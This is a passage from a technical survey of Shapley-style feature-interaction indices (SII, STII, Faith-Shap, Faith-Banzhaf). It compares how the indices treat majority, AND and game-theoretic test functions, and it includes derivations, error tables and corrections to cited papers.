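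### Is a zero average a mistake?

A defender of the classical index can reply that its value of zero for the majority function is correct, because synergy and redundancy do balance on average. The mistake is to read "no interaction on average" as "no interaction", and any single average can be misread this way.

The reply is correct but limited. A practical remedy, suggested by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, is to split the index by context size. The split index is +1 and −1 for the two sizes next to the majority threshold and zero for all others. This describes the function well, but it requires n − 1 numbers for each pair instead of one.

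This defence is harder to make for the two games, where the classical index's sign, or lack of one, comes largely from the empty context. The average is accurate only under weights that a user may have no reason to accept. The Banzhaf interaction index, which weights all 512 contexts equally, gives pairs about −0.11 in the teamwork game with p = 0.1 and 0.09 for the wind turbines, both with the expected sign.

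Patel and colleagues recommend the Banzhaf index for threshold functions too, because its sign depends on the threshold. But it doesn't solve the original problem. If the function requires at least m of n features, the Banzhaf index of a pair is

[ C(n − 2, m − 2) − C(n − 2, m − 1) ] / 2^(n−2)

The first term counts the contexts that are two features short of the threshold, and the second counts those that are one short. The result is positive when 2m exceeds n + 1 and negative when it is less. Patel and colleagues print n + 3 in place of n + 1, which would give the pairs in a product of three features an index of zero instead of the correct 1/2. For a majority of an odd number of features, 2m equals n + 1, so the Banzhaf index is also zero. With four features, it is −1/4.

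### The same test applied to the Shapley Taylor index

For the majority function with more than two features, the order-2 STII gives each single feature zero, since one feature alone has no effect. The pairs divide the total of 1 equally, by efficiency and symmetry, so each pair gets 2/(n(n − 1)), where n is the number of features. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that "majority functions are all about interaction" and find this intuitively reasonable.

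STII gives the product of all n features the same explanation. One feature alone has no effect and the total is 1, so each pair gets 2/(n(n − 1)). For 20 features, STII assigns zero to each feature and 1/190 to each pair for both functions, although one reaches 1 with ten features and the other requires all 20. The classical index does distinguish them, giving each pair 0 for the first function and 1/19 for the product.

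| Function of n features, n > 2 | STII: feature | STII: pair | SII: feature | SII: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of features present | 1/n | 0 | 1/n | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 2/(n(n − 1)) | 1/n | 0 |
| Product of all features | 0 | 2/(n(n − 1)) | 1/n | 1/(n − 1) |

The classical index does not distinguish the majority function from an average, and STII does not distinguish it from a product.

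STII gives the majority function and the product of all features the same value because of how it weights contexts. The total weight of the contexts of a given size falls by 2/(n(n − 1)) with each additional feature in the context. For majority, the index is the weight of the contexts two features short of the threshold minus the weight of those one short, which is 2/(n(n − 1)). For the product, only the largest context counts, and its weight is also 2/(n(n − 1)). Majority's value is therefore positive only because STII gives smaller contexts more weight. When all context sizes are weighted equally, the function's synergy and redundancy cancel.

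Patel and colleagues object that STII can't capture the sign of the interaction in threshold functions, since every threshold from 2 to n gives the same positive value. More generally, if v depends only on the number of features present, the terms of order 2 are

I_i(v) = v(1) − v(0)

I_{ij}(v) = 2 { v(n) − v(0) − n[v(1) − v(0)] } / (n(n − 1))

These formulas use only the outputs of v with no features, one feature and all features, so any two functions that agree on those outputs have the same explanation. In the teamwork game with p = 0.2, all three outputs are zero, so STII gives zero to every person and every pair. Tsai and colleagues point out that the index then does not reflect what the team earns at intermediate sizes. A team of five or six earns 3, but the explanation is the same as for a game in which every team earns zero.

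With p = 0.1, STII gives each pair +0.1, although the discrete derivative is negative in all but one context. For the wind turbines, where a positive value is expected, it gives −0.29, which is even lower than the classical index's −0.12. Pairwise STII gives more weight to nearly empty contexts than the classical index does, so it is more misleading in both games.

Increasing the order k eventually distinguishes majority from the product, but for large n the explanation must be long. When k is at most the majority threshold, all terms below order k are zero for both functions, and the sets of size k share the total equally. With 20 features, the explanations first differ at k = 11, when sets of ten receive their own coefficients. An explanation of that order has 784,625 terms.

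The test functions therefore distinguish the two indices less than Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest. They do show that the values of the classical index are neither shares of the output nor coefficients of the function. The long product contributes 1 to the output but 5 to the sum of the pairs, and the cross term gives c/2 to pairs whose coefficients are zero. Correcting the lower-order terms restores the total but does not show how well the terms reproduce the function on smaller sets of features. On those sets, the corrected SII has a smaller squared error than STII in the cross example.

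## Faith-Shap: interactions as the best polynomial fit

The corrected SII and STII both give the right total for the full input, but neither is designed to fit v closely on all the smaller subsets. STII is exact on subsets of fewer than k features, but it can be far off on larger subsets other than the full input. Faith-Shap, introduced by Tsai and colleagues, consists of the coefficients of the polynomial of degree k that best fits v over all subsets, under a particular weighting. At order 1, the Shapley values were already known to solve such a fitting problem.

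### Shapley values as a regression

Suppose we want one number φ_i per feature, such that v(S) is close to v(∅) plus the sum of the numbers in S for every subset S. With 20 words, this means about a million equations in 20 unknowns, so in general no choice satisfies them all. Weighted least squares picks the numbers that minimize

Σ_{∅ ≠ S ≠ N} μ(s) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i ∈ S} φ_i ]²

subject to the constraint that the φ_i sum to v(N) − v(∅). If the weights are

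μ(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

then the solution is the Shapley value. In 1992, Hammer and Holzman, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, quoted this theorem from Charnes and three co-authors, whose own account came out in 1988. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) contains a longer proof with matrices.

A short proof uses another form of the weights. As *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) notes, μ(s) equals 1/C(n − 2, s − 1) up to a constant factor. Take the best φ and move a tiny amount from φ_j to φ_i. The constraint still holds, and the fit changes only on subsets that contain exactly one of the two features. Each of these is a context T without i and j, plus one of them. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

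φ_i − φ_j = Σ_T μ(t + 1) · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ] / Σ_T μ(t + 1)

So the difference between the fitted numbers for features i and j is the average difference in the function's value between adding i and adding j to the same context. Since μ(t + 1) is 1/C(n − 2, t), every context size gets the same total weight. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same average. The differences and the total determine all n numbers, so the fitted numbers are the Shapley values.

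Under the same constraint, a fit that weights all subsets equally can violate the dummy axiom. Hammer and Holzman used this weighting and called the result the best faithful linear approximation. It gives each feature its Banzhaf value plus an equal share of the difference between the required total and the sum of the Banzhaf values. A feature that never changes the output gets this share too, and in their six-variable example it is −1/12.

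### From a linear function to degree k

Tsai and colleagues keep the weights and add terms for larger sets. Faith-Shap of order k minimizes

Σ_{∅ ≠ S ≠ N} μ(s) · [ v(S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, t ≤ k} I_T ]²

subject to two exact constraints:

I_∅ = v(∅) and Σ_{t ≤ k} I_T = v(N)

The inner sum is a polynomial of degree k in variables that are 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, and the indices I_T are its coefficients. The two constraints amount to infinite weights on the empty set and the full set. Subtracting the empty-set constraint from the full-set constraint gives the efficiency axiom.

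Faith-Shap belongs to a larger family, the Faith-Interaction indices, which allow any positive weights on subsets, including infinite weights on the empty and full sets. Every index in the family satisfies linearity, but the other axioms restrict the weights. Symmetry holds exactly when the weight of a subset depends only on its size, and efficiency holds exactly when the fit is exact on the empty and full sets. The main theorem states that Faith-Shap is the only index in the family that satisfies these three axioms and the dummy axiom.

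This uniqueness depends on using the same weights at every order. At order 1, only the Shapley values satisfy the four axioms, and by the formula for φ_i − φ_j only the Shapley weights produce them. At order 2 with three features, any positive weights for single features and pairs satisfy all four axioms, because a function with a dummy feature has no three-feature term and the polynomial fits it perfectly whatever the weights are. For example, if pairs weigh twice as much as single features, each feature in an AND function of three features gets −2/9 and each pair gets 5/9, instead of Faith-Shap's −1/6 and 1/2.

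In terms of the Möbius coefficients, the solution for a non-empty set S of at most k features is

I_S(v) = a(S) + (−1)^{k−s} · [ s/(k + s) ] · C(k, s) · Σ_{T ⊋ S, t > k} [ C(t − 1, k) / C(t + k − 1, k + s) ] · a(T)

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives the same formula, and *TT-FSI* (2026) calls the second part a correction term. This term adds a share of every coefficient above order k that involves all of S, and the sign of the share alternates with the size of S. For an AND function of four features at order 3, each triple gets 1/2, each pair −1/5 and each single feature 1/20. Summed over all triples, pairs and single features, these values give 2 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.

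### The shares at order 2

For k = 2 and an AND function of t ≥ 2 features, the formula reduces to

6/(t(t + 1)) for each pair and −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) for each feature

We can derive these shares directly, and the derivation also covers the games below. By the dummy axiom we can ignore features outside the AND function, which leaves a function v(m) of the number m of features present. Let v(0) = 0. By symmetry every pair gets the same value b, and by efficiency the fitted curve must end at v(n). The curve is therefore

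q(m) = m · v(n)/n − b · m(n − m)/2

This is the straight line of the Shapley values minus a parabola that is zero at both ends. Subsets of size m have a total weight proportional to 1/(m(n − m)). When we differentiate the weighted squared error with respect to b, the factor m(n − m) cancels, so the errors v(m) − q(m) must sum to zero over the sizes from 1 to n − 1. Solving for b gives

b = − [ 12/(n(n² − 1)) ] · Σ_{m=1}^{n−1} [ v(m) − m · v(n)/n ]

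The pair value is thus positive when v is below the straight line on average, with every intermediate size weighted equally. For functions of this kind, the classical index uses only the first and last increments, and STII uses only the outputs for zero, one and n features.

For the AND function, n is t and the gap from the line is −m/t at every size m below t. The gaps sum to −(t − 1)/2, so b is 6/(t(t + 1)). The table compares the resulting shares.

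| Size t | Faith-Shap: feature | Faith-Shap: pair | STII: pair | Corrected SII: feature | Corrected SII: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1/6 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| 10 | −8/55 | 3/55 | 1/45 | −2/5 | 1/9 |

Faith-Shap and the corrected SII agree up to t = 3, so they are identical for "not very good" at order 2. Both give −1.05 to the pair "not" and "good" and 0.62 to "good" alone. This fit differs from the model's output by only 0.017 on each of the six intermediate subsets. From four features on, the two indices differ, and the difference becomes large as t grows, with a feature's share tending to zero under Faith-Shap but to −1/2 under the corrected SII.

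### Faith-Banzhaf and the price of an exact total

If we drop the two constraints and weight all subsets equally, we get the index Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. It satisfies generalized 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. Under this axiom, when two features are merged into one player, the order-k term for a set containing that player equals the sum of the two terms obtained by replacing the player with each original feature. With at least three features, Faith-Banzhaf is the only Faith-Interaction index that satisfies generalized 2-efficiency along with linearity, symmetry and dummy.

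Hammer and Holzman had already solved the fitting problem behind it. They proved that the best polynomial of degree k is the only one with the same average discrete derivatives as v at every order up to k. The order-k derivatives of a degree-k polynomial are its order-k coefficients, so these coefficients equal the average order-k derivatives of v, which are the Banzhaf interaction indices. For an AND function of t features, the best quadratic fit has a coefficient of 1/2^(t−2) for each pair, a coefficient of −(t − 2)/2^(t−1) for each feature, and a constant of (t − 1)(t − 2)/2^(t+1).

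An AND function of ten features shows how much the constraints cost. The squared errors here sum over all 1,024 subsets with equal weights.

| Explanation of order 2 | Squared error | Value for all ten features (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Every term zero | 1 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 46 | 1 |
| STII | 90 | 1 |
| Corrected SII | 636 | 1 |

The function is zero on 1,023 subsets, so an explanation that is zero everywhere has a squared error of only 1. Faith-Shap has to reach 1 on the full set with a quadratic curve, which then misses the function on smaller subsets. With nine features present, it predicts 0.65 instead of 0. Faith-Banzhaf has almost no error on the smaller subsets, but it accounts for only 5% of the output on the full set. That makes it of little use to someone who wants a breakdown of this one prediction, though someone studying how the model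 behaves over many partial inputs may well prefer it.

### The teamwork game

Tsai and colleagues illustrate why fit matters with the teamwork game for 11 people, where a team of m ≥ 2 people earns m − p·m(m − 1)/2 and a single person earns nothing. They argue that each person should get about 1 and each pair about −p. Giving each person zero would describe only what people earn alone.

The table gives their values at order 2, together with the corrected SII and each index's prediction for a team of five.

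| Index | p = 0.1: person | p = 0.1: pair | Team of five (true value 4) | p = 0.2: person | p = 0.2: pair | Team of five (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 3.86 | 0.95 | −0.191 | 2.86 |
| STII | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classical SII | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Corrected SII | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.11 | 4.01 | 1.08 | −0.21 | 3.01 |

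The predictions use unrounded values, and those for Faith-Banzhaf include its constant term of −0.24. Faith-Banzhaf is not efficient, so its prediction for the whole team does not equal the actual total. When p = 0.1, it predicts 5.35 instead of 5.5.

The corrected SII gives the right total for all 11 people in both games, but it predicts 2.5 for a team that earns 4 and 1.5 for a team that earns 3. The correction leaves the pair values unchanged and does not fix the classical index's poor fit.

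Faith-Shap's values follow from the formula for b. Without the special rule for a single person, v would be exactly quadratic, and Faith-Shap would give each person 1 and each pair −p. The rule lowers v by 1 at m = 1 only. This raises each pair's value by 12/(11 · 120) = 1/110, to about −p + 0.009, and lowers each person's by 1/22, to about 0.955.

But the game is a quadratic with one exception, at m = 1, which gives an advantage to an index that fits quadratics. Tsai and colleagues mistakenly list it among functions with no coefficients above order 2, although the exception adds a non-zero coefficient for sets of every size. A pair's own Möbius coefficient is 2 − p, or 1.9 when p = 0.1, while Faith-Shap gives the pair −0.091. The expected answers of 1 and −p describe the game for teams of two or more, but they are not its coefficients.

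### The wind-turbine game

For the family of 11 with one free turbine, Tsai and colleagues print the income of m ≥ 2 members as 3m − (m − 2 log(m + 1)). The inner minus sign is a slip, since a cost of m + 2 log(m + 1) leaves

v(m) = 2m − 2 ln(m + 1)

Their reported values match this version. For example, v(11) is 17.03, so each Shapley value is 17.03/11 = 1.55, as reported. The printed equation would give 2.45.

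| Index, order 2 | Member | Pair | Five members (true value 6.4) | All eleven (true value 17.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 1.20 | 0.07 | 6.7 | 17.0 |
| STII | 3 | −0.29 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| Classical SII | 1.55 | −0.12 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| Corrected SII | 2.14 | −0.12 | 9.5 | 17.0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.19 | 0.09 | 6.4 | 17.7 |

Among the indices based on Shapley values, only Faith-Shap gives the positive interaction that Tsai and colleagues expect. STII is far off at five members because it extrapolates from the first member's free turbine, which is worth 3. The classical index is very close at five members by chance, but it misses the total by more than 6.

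In discussing their table, they write that only the two Banzhaf indices capture the positive effect, but the table and the next sentence both give Faith-Shap a positive pair value of 0.07.

### The cross term again

Faith-Shap also changes what we can conclude from the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, which Dhamdhere and colleagues used to argue against the classical index. With the shares for t = 3, the best fit at order 2 is 1 − c/6 for each feature and c/2 for each pair. Once we correct their printed formula, these are the same values that they criticized the corrected SII for giving.

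| Index | Feature | Pair | Squared error over all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, corrected SII | 1 − c/6 | c/2 | c²/6 |
| STII | 1 | c/3 | c²/3 |
| Classical SII, with Shapley values for features | 1 + c/3 | c/2 | 20c²/3 |

With c = 12, Faith-Shap gives −1 to each feature and 6 to each pair. It therefore predicts −1 for one feature, where the true value is 1, and 4 for two features, where the true value is 2. STII is exact for single features but predicts 6 for two features. Faith-Shap makes six errors of 2, and STII makes three errors of 4. Both give the correct value of 15 for all three features.

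The closest quadratic fit, like the classical index, can therefore give a negative value to a feature that always raises the output. Hammer and Holzman pointed this out for equal weights, using x₁x₂x₃. This function never decreases when x₁ goes from 0 to 1, but its best quadratic approximation does when the other two variables are 0. They concluded that the best quadratic approximation is closer to the function than the best linear one, but preserves its properties less well.

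This answers the objection only for someone who wants the terms to predict v on smaller subsets. If a feature's term should measure the feature's effect on its own, 1 − c/6 is still wrong and STII's value of 1 is right. The corrected SII also doesn't always fit better than STII, as its error of 636 on the ten-feature AND function shows.

### Is Faith-Shap the natural extension?

The interaction versions of the Shapley value's four axioms hold for Faith-Shap, but also for STII, the corrected SII and infinitely many other indices. Requiring a weighted least-squares fit excludes the others, so this requirement is effectively a fifth axiom. Tsai and colleagues nevertheless call Faith-Shap the natural generalization of the Shapley value, on the grounds that it needs no axiom beyond the four. The fit requirement is simple, and the Shapley value meets it at order 1. But the Shapley value also meets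 other conditions at that order, such as being an average of marginal contributions, and extending those leads to other indices.

One argument for the regression is that its fits at different orders are consistent. Fitting a linear function to the best polynomial of degree k, with the same weights, gives the Shapley values of v again. Hammer and Holzman proved the equal-weight version for any two degrees. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that, for any chosen collection of fitted interactions, splitting each interaction equally among its members returns the Shapley values. At order 2, though, equal splitting returns the Shapley values for every index that satisfies the four axioms, so this property can't distinguish between them.

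The weights are harder to defend. For a 20-word sentence, subsets of 1 and 19 words carry 30% of the total weight, while the 184,756 subsets of ten words carry less than 3%. An error on a single word counts 48,620 times as much as the same error on one subset of ten words. The dummy axiom and the exact total require these proportions, but nothing about language models suggests that they are right.

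The pair terms depend less on extreme inputs than these figures suggest. Tsai and colleagues give a formula that expresses each term of order k as a weighted average of discrete derivatives. For a pair among 20 words, contexts of t other words have a total weight of (t + 1)(19 − t)/1330. The empty context gets 1.4%, compared with 5.3% under the classical index and 10% under STII, while contexts of nine words get 7.5% in total. Extreme inputs matter less because a pair's term changes the fitted curve most at medium sizes, where m(n − m) is large, and this offsets the small weights used in the fit at those sizes.

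Faith-Shap is therefore quite robust to odd behavior on nearly empty inputs. If a model scores every one-word input too high by ε, each word's term at order 2 rises by 0.014ε and each pair's falls by 0.0015ε. Under STII, each word's term rises by ε and each pair's falls by 0.1ε.

The lower-order terms are harder to interpret. Tsai and colleagues consider it a strength that these terms, unlike those of STII, take all subsets into account. But a feature's term then includes a negative share of every interaction among three or more features. The term is the feature's coefficient in the best fit, and describes neither the feature alone nor its average effect. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, add that no known formula expresses these lower-order terms through discrete derivatives. They also object that the values depend on k, which complicates the relationship between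 explanations of different orders.

The best fit can still be a poor one. For the majority function with an odd number of features, the output is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the gaps from the straight line cancel and the formula for b gives zero. Faith-Shap of order 2 therefore assigns 1/n to each feature and nothing to any pair, as the classical index does. It gives the same terms for the fraction of features present. With 21 features, the fit predicts 10/21 for a set of ten when the true output is 0. The terms alone don't show this error, so a user should report the remaining error along with them.

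### The classical index also solves a regression

For a long time, a link to least squares seemed to separate Faith-Shap from the classical index. Fumagalli and colleagues found one for the classical index too, though of a different kind. They take the Shapley values first and keep them fixed. In the second step, they fit pair terms I_{ij} to what the Shapley values leave unexplained:

v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i ∈ S} φ_i ≈ −½ · Σ_{ij : exactly one of i, j in S} I_{ij}

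The right-hand side is what the corrected SII adds to the linear fit. The correction subtracts half of each pair's value from each of its two members. If both members are in S, the two subtractions cancel the pair's own term, and if only one is, minus half the pair's value remains.

The weights are 1/C(n − 4, s − 2) for subsets of 2 to n − 2 features, and they grow without limit for subsets of 0, 1, n − 1 and n features. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with at least four features, the solution in this limit is the classical index for pairs. Infinite weights act as exact constraints in Faith-Shap, but they can't here, because the right-hand side is the same for a single feature and for its complement, while the left-hand side usually differs. The fit therefore has to fall between the two left-hand values.

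When v depends only on the number of features, this compromise alone determines the pair value. The fit averages the gaps from the straight line at sizes 1 and n − 1 and ignores all other sizes. In the teamwork game with p = 0.1, the gaps are −0.5 for one person and +0.5 for ten, so they cancel and every pair gets zero. The regression is optimal for its own weights, but it gives weight only to the smallest and largest teams, so a team of five doesn't affect the result.

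For orders above 2, Fumagalli and colleagues have only conjectures, which they checked numerically. Even if these hold, the regression would produce only the part of the index that comes from subsets of k to n − k features. The remaining subsets enter through the explicit weights of the classical formula. The claim that the classical index gives an optimal approximation has therefore been proved only for single features and pairs.

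A different connection between the classical index and polynomial fits holds at every order. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) considers the best polynomial of degree k when each feature is present independently with a given probability. If this probability is x for every feature, the coefficients of order k are the partial derivatives of the multilinear extension at (x, …, x). Averaging them uniformly over x from 0 to 1 gives the classical index, because that index is the integral of these derivatives along the diagonal. For pairs, Faith-Shap of order 2 averages the same coefficients with density 6x(1 − x), which gives more weight to inputs with about half of the features present.

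## When an index returns the function's coefficients

For the three-word phrase "not very good", STII and Faith-Shap give different values for every pair at order 2, but both return the Möbius coefficients at order 3. The efficient indices return the coefficients when k is at least the size of the largest interaction in v, which can be much smaller than the number of features. Even a model with thousands of features may contain no interactions larger than pairs, so k = 2 would be enough.

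### The exact case

Suppose v has no Möbius coefficient above order k, so a(T) = 0 for every set T of more than k features. Then STII, Faith-Shap and the corrected SII of order k all give

I_S(v) = a(S) for every non-empty set S with s ≤ k

The classical SII is sure to give a(S) only when S has exactly k features.

For sets of size k, all four indices return the function's coefficients. As Gevaert and Saeys (2024) note in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Δ_S v(T) is the sum of a(S ∪ L) over all subsets L of T. If S has k features, then S ∪ L has more than k features for every non-empty L, and its coefficient is zero. The discrete derivative therefore equals a(S) for every T. In all four indices, the term for S is an average of these derivatives, so it also equals a(S).

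Smaller sets need a separate argument for each index. STII defines the terms for these sets as their Möbius coefficients. For Faith-Shap, v is a polynomial of degree k, so the polynomial with coefficients a(S) fits it without error and meets both constraints. No other polynomial fits exactly, because every subset has positive weight and the coefficients of v are unique. Tsai and colleagues' formula gives the same result, since its correction term contains only coefficients above order k. The argument for the corrected SII uses a formula from the next subsection. The classical SII does not return the coefficient of a smaller set, because it adds a share of the coefficient of every larger set containing it. In x₁x₂, for example, it gives each feature 1/2, although neither has any effect alone.

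The converse is false. The function (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) contains only pairs, with coefficients of 1 and −1, and each feature belongs to one pair of each sign. All four Shapley values are therefore zero, which matches the coefficients of the single features. An index of order 1 thus returns the correct coefficients but captures none of the function's terms. A user can detect this only by comparing the index's terms with v on smaller subsets. For example, when only the first two features are present, the index's terms sum to 0 but the output is 1.

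Bordt and von Luxburg prove the recovery result for generalized additive models, which are sums of functions of at most k features each and can be highly non-linear in each feature. Their theorem requires the marginal version of feature removal, which draws absent features from the data independently of the values of the present ones. The contribution to v of a summand that uses only the features in T then depends only on which of those features are present, so v, like the model, has no interactions among more than k features. The same holds when absent features are set to a fixed baseline.

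The conditional version has this property only if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with the model x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. At the input (2, 1) with ρ = 0.5, knowing x₁ = 2 raises the expected value of x₂ to 1, so v({1}) is 3 rather than 2. The coefficients are 3 for x₁, 1.5 for x₂ and −1.5 for their interaction, which comes from the correlation in the data because the model has no interactions. The Shapley values are 2.25 and 0.75 instead of 2 and 1.

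STII, Faith-Shap and the corrected SII coincide only when k is high enough for the function, so Gevaert and Saeys overstate the theorem when they say it shows the three are equivalent.

### Inverting the classical index

The classical SII mixes the coefficients, but it does so reversibly. If we compute it for every set of features, we can recover each coefficient from

a(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} B_{t−s} I_T(v)

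where the B's are the Bernoulli numbers, with B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2 and B₂ = 1/6. Bordt and von Luxburg trace this to a 1997 paper by Grabisch, and Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens included it in their 2000 paper on equivalent representations of set functions.

To prove it, replace each I_T with its expression in coefficients, the sum of a(R)/(r − t + 1) over all R containing T. Now fix one set R that has m more features than S. There are C(m, j) sets T between S and R with j features more than S, so a(R) appears in the total with the factor

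Σ_{j=0}^{m} C(m, j) B_j / (m − j + 1) = [ 1/(m + 1) ] · Σ_{j=0}^{m} C(m + 1, j) B_j

This is 1 when m = 0. When m is 1 or more, the sum on the right is zero by the recursive definition of the Bernoulli numbers, so only a(S) is left.

For an AND function of two features, the classical index is 1/2 for each feature and 1 for the pair. The formula gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 − 1/2 · 1 = 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair. It also recovers the whole three-feature majority function, for which the classical index looked odd. The index values there are 1/3 for each feature, 0 for each pair and −2 for the triple. Each pair's coefficient is 0 − 1/2 · (−2) = 1, and each feature's is 1/3 − 0 + 1/6 · (−2) = 0.

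This also completes the proof for the corrected SII. In an appendix, Bordt and von Luxburg write the corrected value of S at order k as the same sum, stopped at sets of k features. If v has no coefficients above order k, the classical index of every set of more than k features is zero, so the truncated sum equals the full sum.

The inversion is useful mainly for small n, because it requires 2^n values and the Bernoulli numbers eventually grow, with B₁₈ at about 55. With 20 features, an error in the classical index of the full set is multiplied by about 55 in every pair's coefficient. Someone who can evaluate v on all subsets can avoid this amplification by computing the coefficients directly.

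### A claim about SHAP interaction values

Nohara, Inoguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP*, used STII to explain a model trained on 29,080 hospital patients, of whom 315 had colon cancer. To justify the choice, they consider a function F of three features, which is the sum of one term for each feature (f_x, f_y and f_z) and two pairwise interaction terms (g_xy and g_xz). They state that STII returns each of these terms, while SHAP interaction values cannot separate them. STII does return each term if each is zero whenever one of its features is at the baseline, but the claim about SHAP interaction values is wrong. Those values are the corrected SII of order 2, and F has no coefficient above order 2, so the two methods give identical results.

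Checking one feature, x, is enough. Its Shapley value is f_x plus half of g_xy and half of g_xz. The main effect is this value minus half of each pair's index. Those indices are g_xy and g_xz, so the main effect is f_x. The confusion may come from the layout of the SHAP matrix, where a single entry contains only half of an interaction.

The choice could still matter for the trained model, which may contain larger interactions. Nohara and colleagues point out that, at a bilirubin level of 1.2 mg/dl, the Shapley values of bilirubin range from about −0.4 to −0.2, whereas the main effects under STII are almost all close to −0.3. They attribute the change to the removal of interactions, but STII would give this result for any model, because bilirubin is the only patient feature that affects its main effect, v({i}) − v(∅).

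For an income classifier with 10 features, Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the corrected SII values for age at orders 1, 2, 4 and 10. The points approached a single curve as the order increased, so spread at order 2 indicates interactions among three or more features. The main effects of STII would not show these interactions.

### When the order is too low

If the function contains interactions among more than k features, the indices attribute them to sets of at most k features. The table shows the resulting values for an AND function at order 2. In each cell, the first number is for a single feature and the second is for a pair.

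| Size of the AND | Möbius coefficients | Classical SII | Corrected SII | STII | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/2 | −1/6, 1/2 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/3 | −1/4, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 | −0.2, 0.3 |

In the first row, the exact case, the three efficient indices match the function's coefficients. In the other rows, no index matches the coefficients for pairs, and only STII matches those for single features.

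This makes STII fit the function less closely. With three of the four features present, an AND of four is 0, but STII's terms sum to 3 · 1/6 = 0.5 and Faith-Shap's sum to 3 · (−0.2) + 3 · 0.3 = 0.3. Over all 16 subsets, the squared errors sum to 1.17 for STII and 0.58 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap gets closer by giving each feature −0.2 instead of its coefficient of zero. On this function, the corrected SII has a total squared error of 0.67, and its values for single features are further from the coefficients than Faith-Shap's.

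Such shares can hide a nonzero coefficient. In 0.2·x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, only the first feature has an effect by itself. Faith-Shap of order 2 gives it 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and gives each of the other three −0.2. STII of the same order correctly gives 0.2 to the first feature and 0 to the rest, but it has the same weakness for pairs. In −(1/6)·x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, it gives 0 to the pair x₁x₂, the only pair with a nonzero coefficient.

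A user who wants the function's coefficients should use the Shapley Taylor index and rely only on the terms below the index's order, k. To get reliable pairwise coefficients, they would run it at order 3 and ignore the triples.

### Coefficients of v and coefficients in the formula

Even an index that equals a(S) exactly doesn't return the coefficients in the model's formula. Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3) with the baseline (1, 1). The outputs are v(∅) = 1, v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 3 and v({1, 2}) = 6. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for the first feature, 2 for the second and 2 for the pair. But the formula has no terms for single features, and its coefficient for x₁x₂ is 1.

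Both descriptions are correct. Rewriting the formula around the baseline gives

x₁x₂ = 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

and at (2, 3) the last three terms are 1, 2 and 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the single features get nothing and the pair gets 6. The formula's coefficient can be recovered here by dividing the interaction by the distances from the baseline, 2/(1 · 2) = 1 in the first case and 6/(2 · 3) = 1 in the second. For smaller sets inside a larger product, this doesn't work. If the model is x₁x₂x₃ and the baseline is 1 for every feature, the three pairs get coefficients too, although the formula contains no products of two features.

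Changing the baseline can thus create terms for subsets of an interaction, but never for larger sets. This can change the recovered coefficients, but not the order k needed for exact recovery.

The marginal version averages over many baselines from the data instead of using one. The coefficient of a single feature becomes the mean output with that feature fixed, minus the overall mean. Coefficients of larger sets use the same alternating sum as before.

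If the features are independent, the result is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. It splits a function into a constant, effects of single features, effects of pairs and so on. Each effect averages to zero over any one of its features, whereas under a fixed baseline an effect is zero whenever one of its features has its baseline value. The ANOVA effects are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. For x₁x₂ with independent features of mean 1 and variance 1, the two single effects and the interaction each have variance 1, so the product has variance 3.

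At (2, 3), this average again gives 1, 2 and 2, because x₁x₂ is linear in each feature and the means equal the old baseline. The two methods can differ for other functions. For the model x₁² at x₁ = 2, a baseline of 1 gives a main effect of 4 − 1 = 3. Averaging over data with mean 1 and variance 1 gives 4 − 2 = 2, because the mean of x₁² is 2.

Correlation between features also changes the coefficients, even in the marginal version. If the two features in x₁x₂ have a covariance of 0.5, the mean output rises from 1 to 1.5, and the coefficients at (2, 3) become 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. This is no longer the ANOVA decomposition, because the single effects don't average to zero, but the function still has order 2.

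No removal method yields the "true" decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of writing f as a sum of functions of feature subsets corresponds to some v whose coefficients are those functions. Gevaert and Saeys reach a similar conclusion for removal-based explanations in general. Anyone who claims that an index has recovered a model's interactions therefore has to name the removal method as well as the index.

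### Tests against known interactions

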